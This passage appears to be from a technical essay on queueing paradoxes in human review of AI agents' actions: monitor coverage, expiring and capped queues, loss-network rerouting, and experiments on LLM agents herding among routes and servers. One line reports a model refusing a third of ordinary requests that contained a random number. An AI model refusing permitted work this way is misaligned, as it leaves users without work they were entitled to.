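The timer makes the paradox much weaker but doesn't remove it. Between 6 and 10, each increase in direct capacity still adds a few minutes of delay. The delay peaks at 90 minutes, at a capacity of about 10.7, because an item in a batch waits at most an hour before its half-hour review. A half-hour timer would lower the peak to 60 minutes.

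A timer also creates more batches. At a direct capacity of 9, the average batch has 2.8 items instead of 6, and reviewers start one about every hour and a half instead of every four hours. If a small batch takes as long to review as a full one, the extra batches take up much more of their time. Wei and colleagues show that, for the same average number of shipments, closing batches on size alone gives a shorter average wait than adding a timer. But they take the arrival rate as given, whereas the timer helps here mainly by stopping agents from abandoning the batches.

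### When the platform assigns the route

A platform that minimises total delay avoids the paradox, with or without a timer. At a direct capacity of 8, it would send 4 items an hour to direct review, where they take 15 minutes, and 6 to the batches, where they take 55. Both times are shorter than the 86 minutes each item would take if agents chose for themselves. But the platform has to enforce this split, because any agent assigned to a batch would choose direct review if it could.

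Even a crude rule, such as keeping the original split of 5 and 5, works fairly well. With that split, when direct capacity rose from 6 to 8, batch review would still have taken 60 minutes and direct review would have taken 20, for an average of 40. But sending each item to whichever route has the shorter average delay would bring the paradox back.

### Limited staff for the batches

The example assumes that a reviewer is always free to start a full batch. With one batch team, a full batch may have to wait for the previous one to finish. Afimeimounga compared the two cases and found that, with a single server, the delay no longer falls steadily as traffic rises. At light loads, more traffic fills batches sooner, but at heavy loads, full batches have to wait for the server.

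Having a single batch review team makes little difference at the 60-minute equilibrium. The batches receive 5 items an hour, so one fills every 72 minutes on average. If each review takes exactly half an hour, only about one batch in 25 fills within half an hour of the previous one. These overlaps become rarer as direct capacity grows and agents leave batch review. A single team would matter more if the company sent all 10 items an hour to batches, because the team would be busy 83% of the time and the delay would be longer than 45 minutes.

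Direct and batch review may also share staff. *Equilibrium Analysis and Social Optimization of a Selectable Single or Time-Based Batch Service* (Nakamura and Phung-Duc, 2024) models customers who enter the same single-server queue either directly or after waiting for a batch that leaves at random times. If a company's two routes share reviewers like this, a new hire speeds up both, and the figures for adding capacity to direct review alone don't apply.

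The company can also improve the batch route. In the original example, with a direct capacity of 6, cutting the batch review from 30 minutes to 20 lowers the delay on both routes from 60 minutes to 49. Keeping the review at 30 minutes but reducing the batch size from six to four lowers the delay to 47. Either change moves some agents from the direct queue to the batch route, so items in the direct queue clear sooner even though the direct reviewers work no faster.

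## Larger early checks, full queues and expired requests: how finished work falls

In the example with direct and batch review, adding reviewers lengthened delays, but the system still finished ten items an hour. Other changes can reduce the amount of finished work, even when agents have no choice of route. Expanding an early check can send humans more items than they can handle, and items can be lost because a queue is full or because they expire.

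### A monitor that flags more

A company's agents take 1,000 actions an hour. A monitor checks a random 30% of them and flags 5% of those, so 15 actions an hour go to a pool of human reviewers that can clear 20 an hour. If the pool behaves like a single reviewer with exponentially distributed review times, the average delay is 1/(20 − 15) hours, or 12 minutes.

The company then buys more computing power for the monitor. If the monitor checks 38% of actions, the humans get 19 items an hour and the delay rises to 60 minutes. If it checks 50%, they get 25 an hour and their queue grows by five items every hour. Tay's theorem about checks in series doesn't rule out this slowdown, because it assumes that every item visits the same stations as before.

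If agents carry on with other actions while a flagged one waits for a human, the only finished work the company loses at 50% coverage is the five flagged actions, out of 1,000, that join the backlog each hour. The loss is much larger if an agent has to stop until a human clears its flagged action.

For example, a fleet might have a fixed size of 103 agents, each of which takes ten actions an hour when it isn't waiting. At 30% coverage, about 100 agents are working at any time and three are waiting. At 50% coverage, the monitor sends one action in 40 to a human. The humans can clear 20 an hour, so the fleet can't take more than 20 × 40 = 800 actions an hour, and about 23 agents are waiting.

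| Actions the monitor checks | Flags per hour at 1,000 actions an hour | Delay at that rate | Actions finished per hour by the fixed fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15 | 12 min | about 1,000 |
| 38% | 19 | 60 min | about 960 |
| 50% | 25 | no limit | about 800 |
| 100% | 50 | no limit | about 400 |

The company may still want the extra coverage. If the monitor is equally accurate on the additional actions, checking 38% instead of 30% catches about 27% more harmful actions. But the human reviewers also need more capacity. To keep the delay at 12 minutes with 50% coverage, the pool would have to clear 30 items an hour instead of 20.

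The calculation also assumes that the monitor picks actions at random. If it already checks the riskiest ones, the next 20% will probably produce fewer flags and add less work for the humans.

### When agents choose the time of submission

Enlarging an early check can also do harm without producing any extra flags. De Palma, Arnott and Lindsey (1993) showed this for roads in *Properties of Dynamic Traffic Equilibrium Involving Bottlenecks, Including a Paradox and Metering*. In their model, two groups of drivers have fixed routes through a corridor with two bottlenecks but choose when to travel. Widening the upstream bottleneck eases congestion there but can add more downstream than it removes, which raises total travel costs.

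The approach goes back to William Vickrey's 1969 model, which Small reviews in *The Bottleneck Model*. In that model, drivers weigh time spent in a queue against arriving at the wrong time.

A review system has the same trade-off if many agents face one deadline. Two teams each have 60 code changes that must clear by 6 p.m. Team 1's changes go through a security check and then a shared human pool. Team 2's go straight to the pool, which clears 60 changes an hour. Clearing early is a nuisance because the surrounding code keeps changing, so each agent picks the submission time that minimizes its hours in queues plus half the hours it clears early. Reviews themselves take a constant time.

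If the security check can handle 40 changes an hour, half of team 1's changes get through both stages before the pool becomes busy at 4:30 p.m. The pool then clears the remaining 90 changes by 6 p.m. A team 2 change either clears up to an hour and a half early or waits up to 45 minutes, and either outcome is as bad as 45 minutes in a queue. For team 1, whose changes also wait at the security check, the equivalent is 67.5 minutes.

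The company now speeds up the security check to 60 changes an hour. Team 1's agents can all submit closer to the deadline, so all 120 changes compete for the pool between 4 and 6 p.m.

| | Security check at 40 an hour | Security check at 60 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per team 1 change | 67.5 min | 60 min |
| Cost per team 2 change | 45 min | 60 min |
| Average | 56 min | 60 min |

Team 1 gains 7.5 minutes per change and team 2 loses 15. The slower check had spread out team 1's changes, which left the pool freer for team 2 near the deadline. In this example, the best speed for the security check is about 44 changes an hour. De Palma and colleagues likewise found that the best upstream capacity is never larger than the best downstream capacity. They also found that metering (limiting how fast traffic is let through) can help. Here the company could keep the fast check and release at most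 44 changes an hour to the pool.

*Detecting dynamic traffic assignment capacity paradoxes in saturated networks* (2003) extends this kind of analysis to general networks with a queue on every link. It gives an exact condition under which added capacity raises total travel cost, and a way to test for it from the network's structure.

All 120 changes clear by 6 p.m. with either security check, so the only harm in this example is to how long changes wait and how early they clear. Throughput would fall only if the extra waiting kept agents from starting new work.

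### Requests that expire

The purchase orders described earlier expire if nobody decides on them within 600 seconds. An expiry rule limits how long an agent waits, but it can waste reviewers' time if they keep reviewing expired requests.

Return to the pool that can clear 20 items an hour. Items now expire an hour after submission, and reviewers take them in order without noticing which ones have expired. For a single-server queue of this kind, the chance that an item takes longer than t hours is e^(−(μ − λ)t). The number cleared in time is therefore

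λ × (1 − e^(−(20 − λ)))

per hour, where λ is the number of flags.

| Actions the monitor checks | Flags per hour | Cleared too late | Cleared in time, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15 | 0.7% | 14.9 |
| 34% | 17 | 5% | 16.2 |
| 36% | 18 | 14% | 15.6 |
| 38% | 19 | 37% | 12.0 |

Raising coverage from 34% to 38% sends the human reviewers two more items an hour, but they clear four fewer in time. More than a third of their reviews come too late to be useful. At 40% coverage the queue grows without limit, and eventually every item expires before the reviewers clear it.

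The problem gets worse if agents resubmit expired items, because these take up reviewers' time too. If resubmissions arrive at random like the other items, the pool can never clear more than about 16.2 items an hour before they expire. A pool that could keep up with nearly 20 new flags an hour can then sustain only 16.

A load below that is still not entirely safe. At 15 new flags an hour, the pool normally receives about 15.1 submissions an hour, counting repeats. But if a surge keeps submissions above about 18.3 an hour for long enough, repeats arrive faster than reviewers can clear them, and the backlog keeps growing after the surge ends.

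Most of this waste disappears if the software removes expired items from the queue before a reviewer opens them. Whether the system denies or allows an action whose review comes too late is a separate choice that matters for safety.

### A queue with a maximum length

A company can also cap the queue and turn items away when it is full. If ρ is the arrival rate divided by the service rate and the queue has room for K items, including the one under review, then the share turned away is

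(1 − ρ)ρ^K / (1 − ρ^(K+1))

With room for ten items, the pool turns away 1.5% of flags at 30% coverage, about 7% at 38% and 22% at 50%. At 50% coverage, it clears 19.5 of the 25 flags that arrive each hour.

Items admitted to the capped queue take only 22 minutes on average, although the same workload would make an uncapped queue grow without limit. A dashboard that shows the delay of completed reviews would therefore look fairly healthy at 50% coverage, so a company with a capped queue needs to count refusals as well as delays. In *Paradoxes in a Multi-criteria Routing Game*, Boukoftane, Altman and colleagues (2017) similarly found that higher loss rates can reduce delay when players care about both.

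A longer queue would let the pool clear slightly more flags, up to 20 an hour, but the other five would still go unreviewed. The cap itself therefore does not cause the lost capacity here.

### Rerouting around a full pool

Telephone engineers have studied systems with no queue for over a century. A call needs a free circuit on every link of its route and holds those circuits until it ends. If any link has no free circuit, the call is lost. Kelly's *Modelling communication networks, present and future* explains these "loss networks" and shows how an extra routing option can make them lose more calls.

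For a single link with C circuits, Erlang's loss formula gives the share of calls lost:

E(ν, C) = (ν^C / C!) / (1 + ν + ν²/2! + … + ν^C/C!)

Here ν is the number of calls that arrive during an average call. Calls that find everyone busy leave, whereas the Erlang C formula for shared queues assumes that they wait.

In Kelly's network, every pair of exchanges has a direct link. If a call's direct link is full, the network tries a two-link path chosen at random and accepts the call if both links have a free circuit. This connects some calls that would otherwise be lost, but each of them uses two circuits instead of one.

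A company could set up something similar for reviews that can't wait. Each of its many specialist pools has ten reviewers, and a review takes an hour on average. If an item's own pool is full, two reviewers, one from each of two other pools, can work on it together in place of one specialist. If either of those pools is full, the company turns the item away.

Let B be the chance that a pool is full. A share B of items look for two other pools, and such an item takes up a place in one only if the other also has room. Each pool's workload is therefore multiplied by 1 + 2B(1 − B), which gives the equation Kelly describes for large networks:

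B = E(ν(1 + 2B(1 − B)), C)

An item drops out if its own pool and at least one of the other two are full, which has a probability of B × (1 − (1 − B)²).

| Items per pool per hour | Turned away without rerouting | Turned away with rerouting | Finished per pool without rerouting | Finished per pool with rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.3% | 1.0% | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| 8 | 12.2% | 12.1% | 7.0 | 7.0 |
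| 10 | 21.5% | 26.1% | 7.9 | 7.4 |
| 12 | 30.2% | 36.7% | 8.4 | 7.6 |

Rerouting works well at 6 items an hour, when most pools have someone free. At 8 it makes almost no difference. At 10 and above, the company finishes fewer items than it would without rerouting, because so many reviewers are doing half of a joint review while items from their own specialty are turned away. The shortcut in the two-pool network also replaced one human review with two, but every item there eventually cleared. Here the drop in finished work doesn't depend on a fixed fleet or any other assumption about how agents respond to delay.

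This can happen even if nobody misjudges anything. An item whose own pool is full loses nothing by trying two others, but the harm falls on later items. Kelly measures this harm by the number of later calls lost because one circuit is occupied. In his example with large links and no protection for direct calls, that number rises to almost two at a certain load, so carrying one more direct call at that load causes the loss of nearly two others.

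Over some ranges of load, Kelly's equation has more than one solution, and a network of large links can settle into either of two states with the same capacity and traffic. In one, few calls are lost and nearly all go direct. In the other, many calls take two-link paths, which fill up the links and push more calls onto two-link paths. The state the network settles into can depend on whether traffic has been rising or falling. Reviewers could therefore stay overloaded after a peak has passed, and current load and staffing alone might not explain why.

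The usual protection in telephone networks is trunk reservation, which keeps the last few free circuits on each link for direct calls. Similarly, a review pool could join outside reviews only when it has, say, at least three reviewers free. Rerouting would then stop automatically as the pools fill up.

The calls in Kelly's model follow a fixed rule. *Braess's paradox in a loss network* (Bean, Kelly and Taylor, 1997) proved that Braess's paradox in the strict sense can also occur in loss networks, so adding a link can make performance worse.

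Layouts that are safe when items can only be delayed can also cause trouble when items can be lost. *Non-Cooperative Routing in Loss Networks* shows that selfish users of parallel links may then have several equilibria, and that some of the difficulties go away if every connection needs the same bandwidth. In a review system, the equivalent would be every item needing the same number of reviewers.

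### Two teams that swap items

Improving a connection can lower throughput even if each item needs only one reviewer. *A routing game in networks with lossy links* (Altman, Kuri and El-Azouzi, 2014) models two stations that can pass data packets to each other. A packet is lost if it arrives at a station while another is being sent, and a fixed share of the packets passed between the stations is lost on the way.

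In review terms, each of two teams has an on-call reviewer who can finish 6 items an hour and has no queue. Each team also has two dispatchers, who each send out 3 items an hour and try to lose as few of their own as possible. A reviewer who receives T items an hour and can finish μ turns away a share T/(T + μ) of them. Here T and μ are both 6, so each reviewer turns away half, and the two teams together finish 6 of the 12 items that arrive each hour.

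The company then lets dispatchers send items to the other team's reviewer, but 12% of transfers fail, perhaps because the other team lacks access to the code. Both reviewers are equally busy, so a transferred item is less likely to be finished than one that stays. A dispatcher still gains by transferring a few items, because its own reviewer then has more time for the rest. At equilibrium, every dispatcher transfers about 30% of its items. The two teams' transfers largely replace each other, so each reviewer still receives about 5.8 items an hour, down from 6 because of the failed transfers. The two teams now lose 50.9% of their items and finish 5.89 an hour instead of 6.

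The 2% loss is small, but it comes from improving the connection. If a quarter or more of transfers failed, no dispatcher would use the connection, and the teams would finish half of all items, or 6 an hour. As engineers reduce the failure rate below 25%, dispatchers begin to transfer items and finished work falls, reaching its lowest point when about 13.5% of transfers fail. Reducing failures further raises output again, and with perfect transfers the teams are back to 6 items an hour.

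As in Kameda's example with two team dispatchers, this paradox occurs only with a few large players. If five or more dispatchers per team split the same traffic, each would have too few items of its own to benefit from a transfer that fails 12% of the time.

Liu, Wang and Zheng (2023), in *Distributed Decisions on Optimal Load Balancing in Loss Networks*, extend the model to many stations with different amounts of traffic, where each user sends all its packets the same way. They measure performance by the total traffic that reaches its destination, which corresponds to throughput in a review system. They prove that in the best assignment, a station that receives traffic from other stations sends none of its own to them. The two teams don't meet this condition, since each sends items to the other.

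Transfers do make sense when one team is busier. If 9 items an hour arrive at one team and 3 at the other, the teams finish 5.6 an hour without a connection. A planner who moved 3 items an hour from the busy team to the quiet one would raise that to 5.9, even with 12% of transfers failing. Liu and colleagues found that selfish choices usually do almost as well as the planner's best assignment, though they can do much worse in some cases.

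### Dearer losses or fewer finished items?

The penalty from losses can rise without a fall in the amount of work that gets done. Ziedins's network of four parallel routes, in which a faster second check makes agents accept riskier places, is an example.

Each check has room for two items. The penalty is 1 for an item refused at the entrance and 2.5 for one lost between the checks. In a review system, the second check could be human review, and items that don't fit there could be sent back to be redone. The higher penalty then represents the work already done on them.

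The chance of losing a new item depends on x, the first check's service rate divided by the two checks' combined rate. If the best available route has one item at each check, the new item is lost only if the item ahead moves on before the second check finishes its current item, and the new item then finishes the first check before the second clears anything. Each of these events has probability x, so the chance of loss is x², and the agent enters if the expected penalty, 2.5x², is less than 1. The chance of loss is x²(2 − x) if there is one item at the first check and two at the second, and x if there are none at the first and two at the second.

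From these conditions, the speed at which each kind of place becomes acceptable is as follows.

| Items at the first check | Items at the second check | Agents enter if the second check's speed, relative to the first, is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 58% |
| 1 | 2 | 92% |
| 0 | 2 | 150% |

An agent prefers a route with an item at the first check to one without, because the item ahead delays the newcomer and gives the second check time to clear a place. When Ziedins doubles the second check's speed from 50% of the first's to 100%, the first two kinds of place in the table become acceptable.

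To see how this affects finished work, suppose the first check handles 21 items an hour and 100 items an hour arrive per route, enough to fill any acceptable place immediately. The table compares the results per route. In the last column, agents may enter only if they are certain to find room at the second check.

| Per hour | Slow second check | Fast second check, agents choose | Fast second check, safe entries only |
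|---|---|---|---|
| Refused at the entrance | 91 | 79 | 86 |
| Lost between the checks | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Cleared | 9 | 14 | 14 |
| Total penalty | 91 | 96.5 | 86 |

Doubling the speed of the second check raises throughput from 9 items an hour to 14, but it also raises the total penalty from 91 to 96.5. So at very high load, Ziedins's paradox is about losses that carry higher penalties, and a company that counted only cleared items would rightly call the upgrade a success.

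The agents' risky entries don't increase throughput, however. With safe entries only, the fast check still clears 14 items an hour, and no first checks are wasted. When agents choose for themselves, the first check processes 21 items for every 14 that clear. The company may not mind wasting seven items an hour if that check is an inexpensive monitor, but the waste matters if people carry out the check or if each lost item represents an hour of an agent's work.

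Whether to allow risky entries depends on the penalties. In another of Ziedins's examples, the penalty for losing an item between the checks is only 0.1. The ranking of policies then largely reverses, and the most permissive policy incurs the lowest penalties.

The effect of the upgrade also depends on the load. With many routes, Ziedins's formulas imply that choosing routes well avoids all losses up to a load of 9 items an hour per route with the slow check and 14 with the fast one. A company with a load of 12 would lose almost nothing after upgrading to the fast check, and would discover the worse losses only if its traffic kept growing.

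## How AI agents choose among congested routes

The earlier calculations of Braess's paradox assume that agents find the fastest route and settle into an equilibrium. In the two-pool network, for instance, the monitor slows everyone only if enough agents notice the shortcut and use it. Researchers have tested this assumption with people, language models and simpler learning programs, but on simulated roads and servers rather than review queues. Most of the experiments also instruct participants to minimise their own time or cost, which a company's agents may not be trying to do.

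### The bridge game

Amnon Rapoport and colleagues published a laboratory test of Braess's paradox in 2009. Goodyear, Guo and Johari describe that experiment and repeat it with language models in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025). In each of 40 rounds, 18 players choose between two routes. On either route, a player loses 10 points for every player on one segment, including themselves, and a fixed 210 points on the other. With nine players on each route, everyone loses 90 + 210 = 300 points, and nobody can reduce their loss by switching.

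A second version of the game adds a free bridge, which lets a player use both congestible segments and neither of the fixed ones. As with the free link in the 4,000-driver example, crossing is always the better choice for an individual player, so at equilibrium all 18 players cross and each loses 180 + 180 = 360 points.

In Rapoport's experiment, an average of 14.8 of the 18 people took the bridge. With the rest split almost evenly, the average cost is about 336 points. The bridge therefore raised the average cost by more than half of the 60 points that the theory predicts.

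Goodyear and colleagues ran the game with 18 agents based on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that is now several generations old. The agents knew about past rounds only from their prompts. The researchers varied this history in three ways: whether it was a full chat transcript or a summary, whether it covered everyone's choices or only the agent's own, and whether it gave the agent's payoff or its regret. Regret is the number of points the agent would have gained by taking the best route, given the others' choices. The table shows the average number of agents on the bridge.

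| Information about past rounds | Full transcript | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs and everyone's choices | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Payoffs and own choices | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Regrets and everyone's choices | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| Regrets and own choices | 17.5 | 17.7 |

So in the same game, the same model either mostly stayed off the bridge or came closer to the equilibrium than people did. Two standard learning algorithms fell between these two results, with about 13.8 players on the bridge.

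Regrets probably had such a strong effect because they showed an agent how much it had lost by not crossing. A review dashboard could do the same by listing how much sooner each item would have cleared through the monitor. Each agent would then make better choices for its own items, but the fleet would reach the slower equilibrium.

The agents that mostly avoided the bridge were not cooperating to keep costs down. In the version without a bridge, agents with full transcripts kept crowding onto the same route, with only about 15% on the less busy one in an average round. For agents with summaries, the share was about 40%. If 15% of the players always took one route and 85% the other, the average cost would be about 344 points instead of 300. Crowding alone can therefore add nearly three quarters as much to the average cost as the bridge does at equilibrium.

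Sun and Li (2025), in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling*, found similar instability on three simulated road networks. When language models revised the route choices themselves each day, traffic kept fluctuating and did not reliably approach equilibrium. Traffic quickly came close to equilibrium when the model only flagged the routes that had worked well and a fixed formula moved traffic towards them in steps that shrank over time. Whether a fleet stabilises can therefore depend as much on the software around the model as on the model.

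### Two equal roads and a warning

Agents can also do much worse than the equilibrium on a network with no shortcut. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 agents choose between two identical roads every day for 60 days. The agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, with reasoning turned off. A road takes 20 + 80n/N minutes when n of the N drivers use it, so both roads take 60 minutes if the drivers split evenly, and a road that carries everyone takes 100.

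Each agent knew these rules, which road it had taken on each of the previous five days, and how long each trip took. The researchers varied only a daily traffic broadcast and ran each version ten times.

| Daily broadcast | Average share of drivers on the busier road | Mean travel time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 96 min |
| Yesterday's travel time on both roads | 73% | 71 min |
| A tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | 63% | 64 min |
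| The same tip, plus a warning | 97% | 95 min |

Drivers received a one-sentence warning that many others were expected to see the tip and switch, so the recommended road might become congested. The warning raised the mean travel time by about half.

The two worst results came from opposite behaviour. Without a broadcast, the agents moved together. In one run, the first day's random assignment put 21 agents on one road and 29 on the other, and the next day the numbers were reversed. Then all 29 agents on the slower road switched while 19 of the other 21 stayed, putting 48 on the same road. From then on, nearly all the agents changed roads every day, so the crowd never split up.

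With the warning, most agents stayed where they were, usually explaining that other drivers would switch to the recommended road. Because nearly all of them reasoned this way, hardly any switched. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, the busy road takes 95 minutes, but an agent that switched alone would need only 26, so this split is not an equilibrium. Yet when the researchers continued the ten runs to day 100, none of the groups left this pattern.

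If every driver flipped a coin, the mean travel time would be 60.8 minutes, lower than with any of the broadcasts. More information didn't always help. Adding yesterday's travel times to the bare tip raised the mean from 64 minutes to 80, although adding them to the warning lowered it from 95 to 86.

Warning only some agents worked better than warning all or none. In groups of 20, some agents received the tip and warning while the rest received yesterday's travel times.

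| Agents warned, out of 20 | Mean travel time |
|---|---|
| 0 | 71 min |
| 5 | 65 min |
| 10 | 69 min |
| 15 | 80 min |
| 20 | 95 min |

Agents that saw only the travel times chose yesterday's less crowded road too often, about 70% of the time. Warned agents chose it about 4% of the time. If 30% of the agents are warned and each group keeps its habits, the two biases cancel out on average, because the share choosing that road is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 4%, or about 50%.

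The crowding depended on the current message. When the researchers replaced the tip and warning with travel times on day 31, at least 86% of the agents changed roads at once, which moved the congestion to the other road. Travel times then took several days to fall to around 70 minutes.

Every prompt, including those without a warning, asked the agent to think about how other drivers might react, which may have strengthened the effect.

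### Other models and more reasoning

Ezaki and colleagues repeated the tip and the warning with two other small models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. In both, the warning cut the share of agents following the tip from about a quarter to 13%. Mean travel time rose by only about 3 minutes for Claude and 5 for Gemini, and neither model settled on a single road. Both were already avoiding the recommended road before the warning, which also made their choices steadier from day to day. The steadier choices offset much of the delay caused by the stronger avoidance.

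Reasoning helped one OpenAI model and hurt another. Under the warning, GPT-5.4 mini's mean travel time was 91.5 minutes in five runs without reasoning, 70 minutes with low reasoning effort, and about 75 with medium. The newer GPT-6 Luna did not lock onto one road with reasoning off. With medium reasoning, its default, it locked onto one road in all ten runs, even when given only the tip. Its mean travel time was 92 minutes with the tip and 90 with the warning. A company therefore can't assume that agents running a newer model, or one that reasons for longer, will spread out better across its review pools.

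The format of the information also matters, and the same format can have opposite effects on different models. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, placed 17 agents at different points on a circle. For 100 steps, each agent read the others' positions relative to its own and then chose to move forward, move back or stay, with no instruction to gather in one place.

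Agents based on GPT-5.4 mini gathered in all 12 runs when they were given the positions as six summary numbers, and in none when they were given a histogram. At the larger of two step sizes, agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5 gathered in every run with histograms and in none with summary numbers. The experiment used points on a circle rather than review queues, so it is only indirect evidence about dashboards. Still, it suggests that a display that keeps one vendor's agents spread out could cause another's to bunch together.

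### People on the same two roads

People handled the warning much better than the AI agents did. Ezaki and colleagues recruited 240 people online to play the two-road game for 40 rounds in groups of 20, with a bonus for shorter travel times. Six groups saw yesterday's travel times and averaged 62.0 minutes. The other six saw the tip and the warning and averaged 61.8. Groups of 20 GPT-5.4 mini agents averaged 73 minutes with yesterday's travel times and 96 with the tip and the warning.

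The people did about as well as coin flips, which would give 62.0 minutes in a group of 20, but they weren't choosing at random. Some mostly followed the report and others mostly avoided it, and they tended to do so throughout the session. These habits balanced out, so on average people chose the less crowded road 51% of the time. The agents varied much less. Under the warning, 98 of 100 agents followed the tip in fewer than a tenth of the rounds, compared with 11 of 120 people.

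The researchers then put people and agents in the same groups and gave everyone the tip and warning. Another 240 people took part, in eight groups of each composition.

| Agents in a group of 20 | Mean for people | Mean for agents | Mean for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 min | 61 min | 61 min |
| 10 | 57 min | 67 min | 62 min |
| 15 | 44 min | 80 min | 71 min |

In groups of 15 agents and five people, 91% of the people's choices were for the road that the agents avoided. If all the agents use one road and all the people use the other, the agents' trip takes 80 minutes and the people's takes 40, so the people came close to the best result that the agents' behaviour allowed. They did this without knowing how many agents were playing. In groups where a quarter of the players were agents, people guessed on average that 63% were.

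The comparison has some weaknesses. The all-human and all-agent groups played at different times, and only the people earned money. The researchers also filled the groups that needed more people before the others, so the groups may have differed in ways other than the number of agents.

The mixed groups give a company reason to look at delays separately for people and agents. If engineers and agents could choose among the same review pools, the engineers might learn to use whichever pool the agents avoided. Their work would then be reviewed quickly, and they might not notice a growing queue of agents' items in another pool.

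### New capacity that agents leave unused

Agents may also fail to notice new capacity, or notice it and all rush to use it. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tests 16 agents that each have one job to finish within four rounds. In each round, an agent sends its job to server A or server B, or waits. Server B can finish two jobs per round. Server A is down for the first two rounds and can then finish six per round. If a server receives more jobs than it can handle, it chooses which to accept at random and rejects the rest, which can be sent again in the next round.

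The agents see a status report that is two rounds old, so it still lists A's capacity as zero after A has recovered. The servers have enough capacity for all 16 jobs, since they can finish two in each of the first two rounds, eight in the third and the last four in the fourth.

#### Noticing the recovery

With the standard instructions and a compact status report, GPT-6 Luna missed 61% of its deadlines. Missed deadlines fell to 7% with the addition of 69 words explaining that server A could start out unavailable and later recover, without saying when. A reminder of similar length about the existing rules reduced them only to 52%.

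The researchers sent every job to server B in the first two rounds to see who would try server A without any sign that it was working. The remaining 12 agents then chose freely. Without the explanation, neither GPT-6 Luna nor Claude Haiku 5.5 tried A in any of 1,152 choices. With the explanation and a compact status report, they chose A about 1% of the time. A longer report, which gave each server its own timestamp and labelled the figures as delayed, raised this to 58% for Luna and 99% for Haiku.

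The equivalent in a review system would be a pool that reopens with more staff while the agents' dashboard still lists it as closed. The new reviewers could sit idle until the dashboard was updated.

#### Crowding onto the recovered server

In another test, nine agents had one round left, and each saw a record of a job that server A had just finished. The two servers had room for eight of the nine jobs, six at A and two at B. The main comparison covered five models, with 24 groups per model.

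Four of the models, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, sent nearly every request to A, leaving B idle, and finished about six jobs per group. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent about two thirds of its requests to B and finished 4.9 jobs. If each agent had independently chosen A with 74% probability, the groups would have finished 7.4 jobs on average.

Sending all nine requests to A isn't an equilibrium either. An agent using A then has a six in nine chance of success, while an agent that switched to B would be certain to succeed. But all the agents had the same prompt and couldn't see one another's choices, so they had no way to settle which of them should switch. When the researchers told the agents that nine of them were competing, Haiku still sent every request to A. The same information reduced Luna's crowding with one report format and increased it with the other.

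Giving agents different prompts helped two of the models. The researchers gave each agent a random number and no instructions for using it. In one comparison, groups finished 7.25 jobs with either Sol or Gemini when every agent had a different number. When all nine agents had the same number, groups finished 5.1 jobs with Sol and 5.5 with Gemini. Both versions used the same prompts overall and differed only in how the researchers distributed them among the groups.

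Giving agents different numbers had almost no effect on Luna and none on Haiku. In a separate test, Opus refused a third of the requests that contained a number. Haiku agents spread out when an explicit rule sent those with a number below 0.22 to B and all others to A. Under that rule, Haiku and Sol each finished 7.5 jobs.

Lockstep switching also occurred in a version where server A never failed. Luna's agents could see how many requests each server had received and rejected in the previous round. All 16 first chose A. The ten that A rejected all moved to B, and the eight that B rejected all went back to A. Every job finished in time, but the agents finished sooner when they couldn't see the request counts.

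Crowding doesn't always reduce finished work. In the nine-agent test, Haiku's loss of two jobs disappeared when only six jobs remained or the agents had one more round. Most review queues hold excess items instead of rejecting them, so crowding there would mainly lengthen delays.

### Learning by trial and error

Simpler programs that learn routes from experience can end up partway to the paradoxical equilibrium. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, 2026) simulates 200 commuters travelling from two starting points to one destination. Each commuter keeps a running estimate of how good each route is. It usually takes the one it rates highest and tries others at random, less often over time.

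In the study's version of Braess's network, adding a link that takes no time to cross raises the total travel time at equilibrium from 300 to 400, while the lowest possible total stays at 300. When all the commuters learned at the same speed, the total settled between 300 and 400, so the paradox still occurred but was milder than the equilibrium predicts.

The researchers then made commuters from one starting point learn up to five times as fast as those from the other. After the link opened, the slower learners had longer trips, and the gap did not close over time. Overall inefficiency was about the same as before, so the gap didn't show up in the average trip time. Teams whose agents adapt to a new review route at different speeds could see a similar gap.

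In a second network, based on the Amsterdam metro, the equilibrium of selfish choices is also the best outcome for everyone, and new lines improve that outcome. But when a hypothetical line was added between the west and east of the city, agents with some combinations of learning speeds never reached the equilibrium. Agents can therefore miss part of the benefit of a good new route, as well as avoid part of the harm from a bad one.

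Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied seven agents that repeatedly chose whether to use a shared resource with room for one to six of them. When the resource had room for fewer than about half the agents, a mix of different models that learned from experience overloaded it more often than agents that chose at random, with odds matched to its capacity. When there was more room, the same mix almost never overloaded it.

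Johnson's language models have only 124 to 410 million parameters, and they don't read instructions or reason about the game. Each predicts the next number in a list of recent demand, and separate code turns that prediction into a probability of using the resource. The results are therefore weak evidence about the agents that companies now use to write software. They are still a reason to test a mixed fleet at the capacity it will actually have, because a mix that works well with plenty of reviewers may do badly with few.

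### Why old queue information causes herding

Much of the crowding in these experiments comes from many agents reacting in the same way to the same report. Old information makes this worse, even for simple programs that don't predict what others will do. An agent with an old report can't see the effect of the agents that arrived before it, as it could in the earlier examples with live queue lengths.

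Suppose ten reviewers can each clear 10 items an hour, and 90 items arrive per hour. A dashboard updates the queue lengths once an hour, and every agent chooses the reviewer with the shortest listed queue. All 90 items that arrive in the next hour go to one reviewer, who clears 10 of them and has 80 left when the dashboard updates. The next 90 items go to another reviewer. If arrivals and reviews are perfectly regular, the average delay is about four hours.

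Choosing a reviewer at random would be much better. Each reviewer would receive 9 items an hour on average, and the delay would be 1/(10 − 9), or one hour, even with the usual random variation in arrivals and review times. The dashboard would have to update about every 15 minutes to match that.

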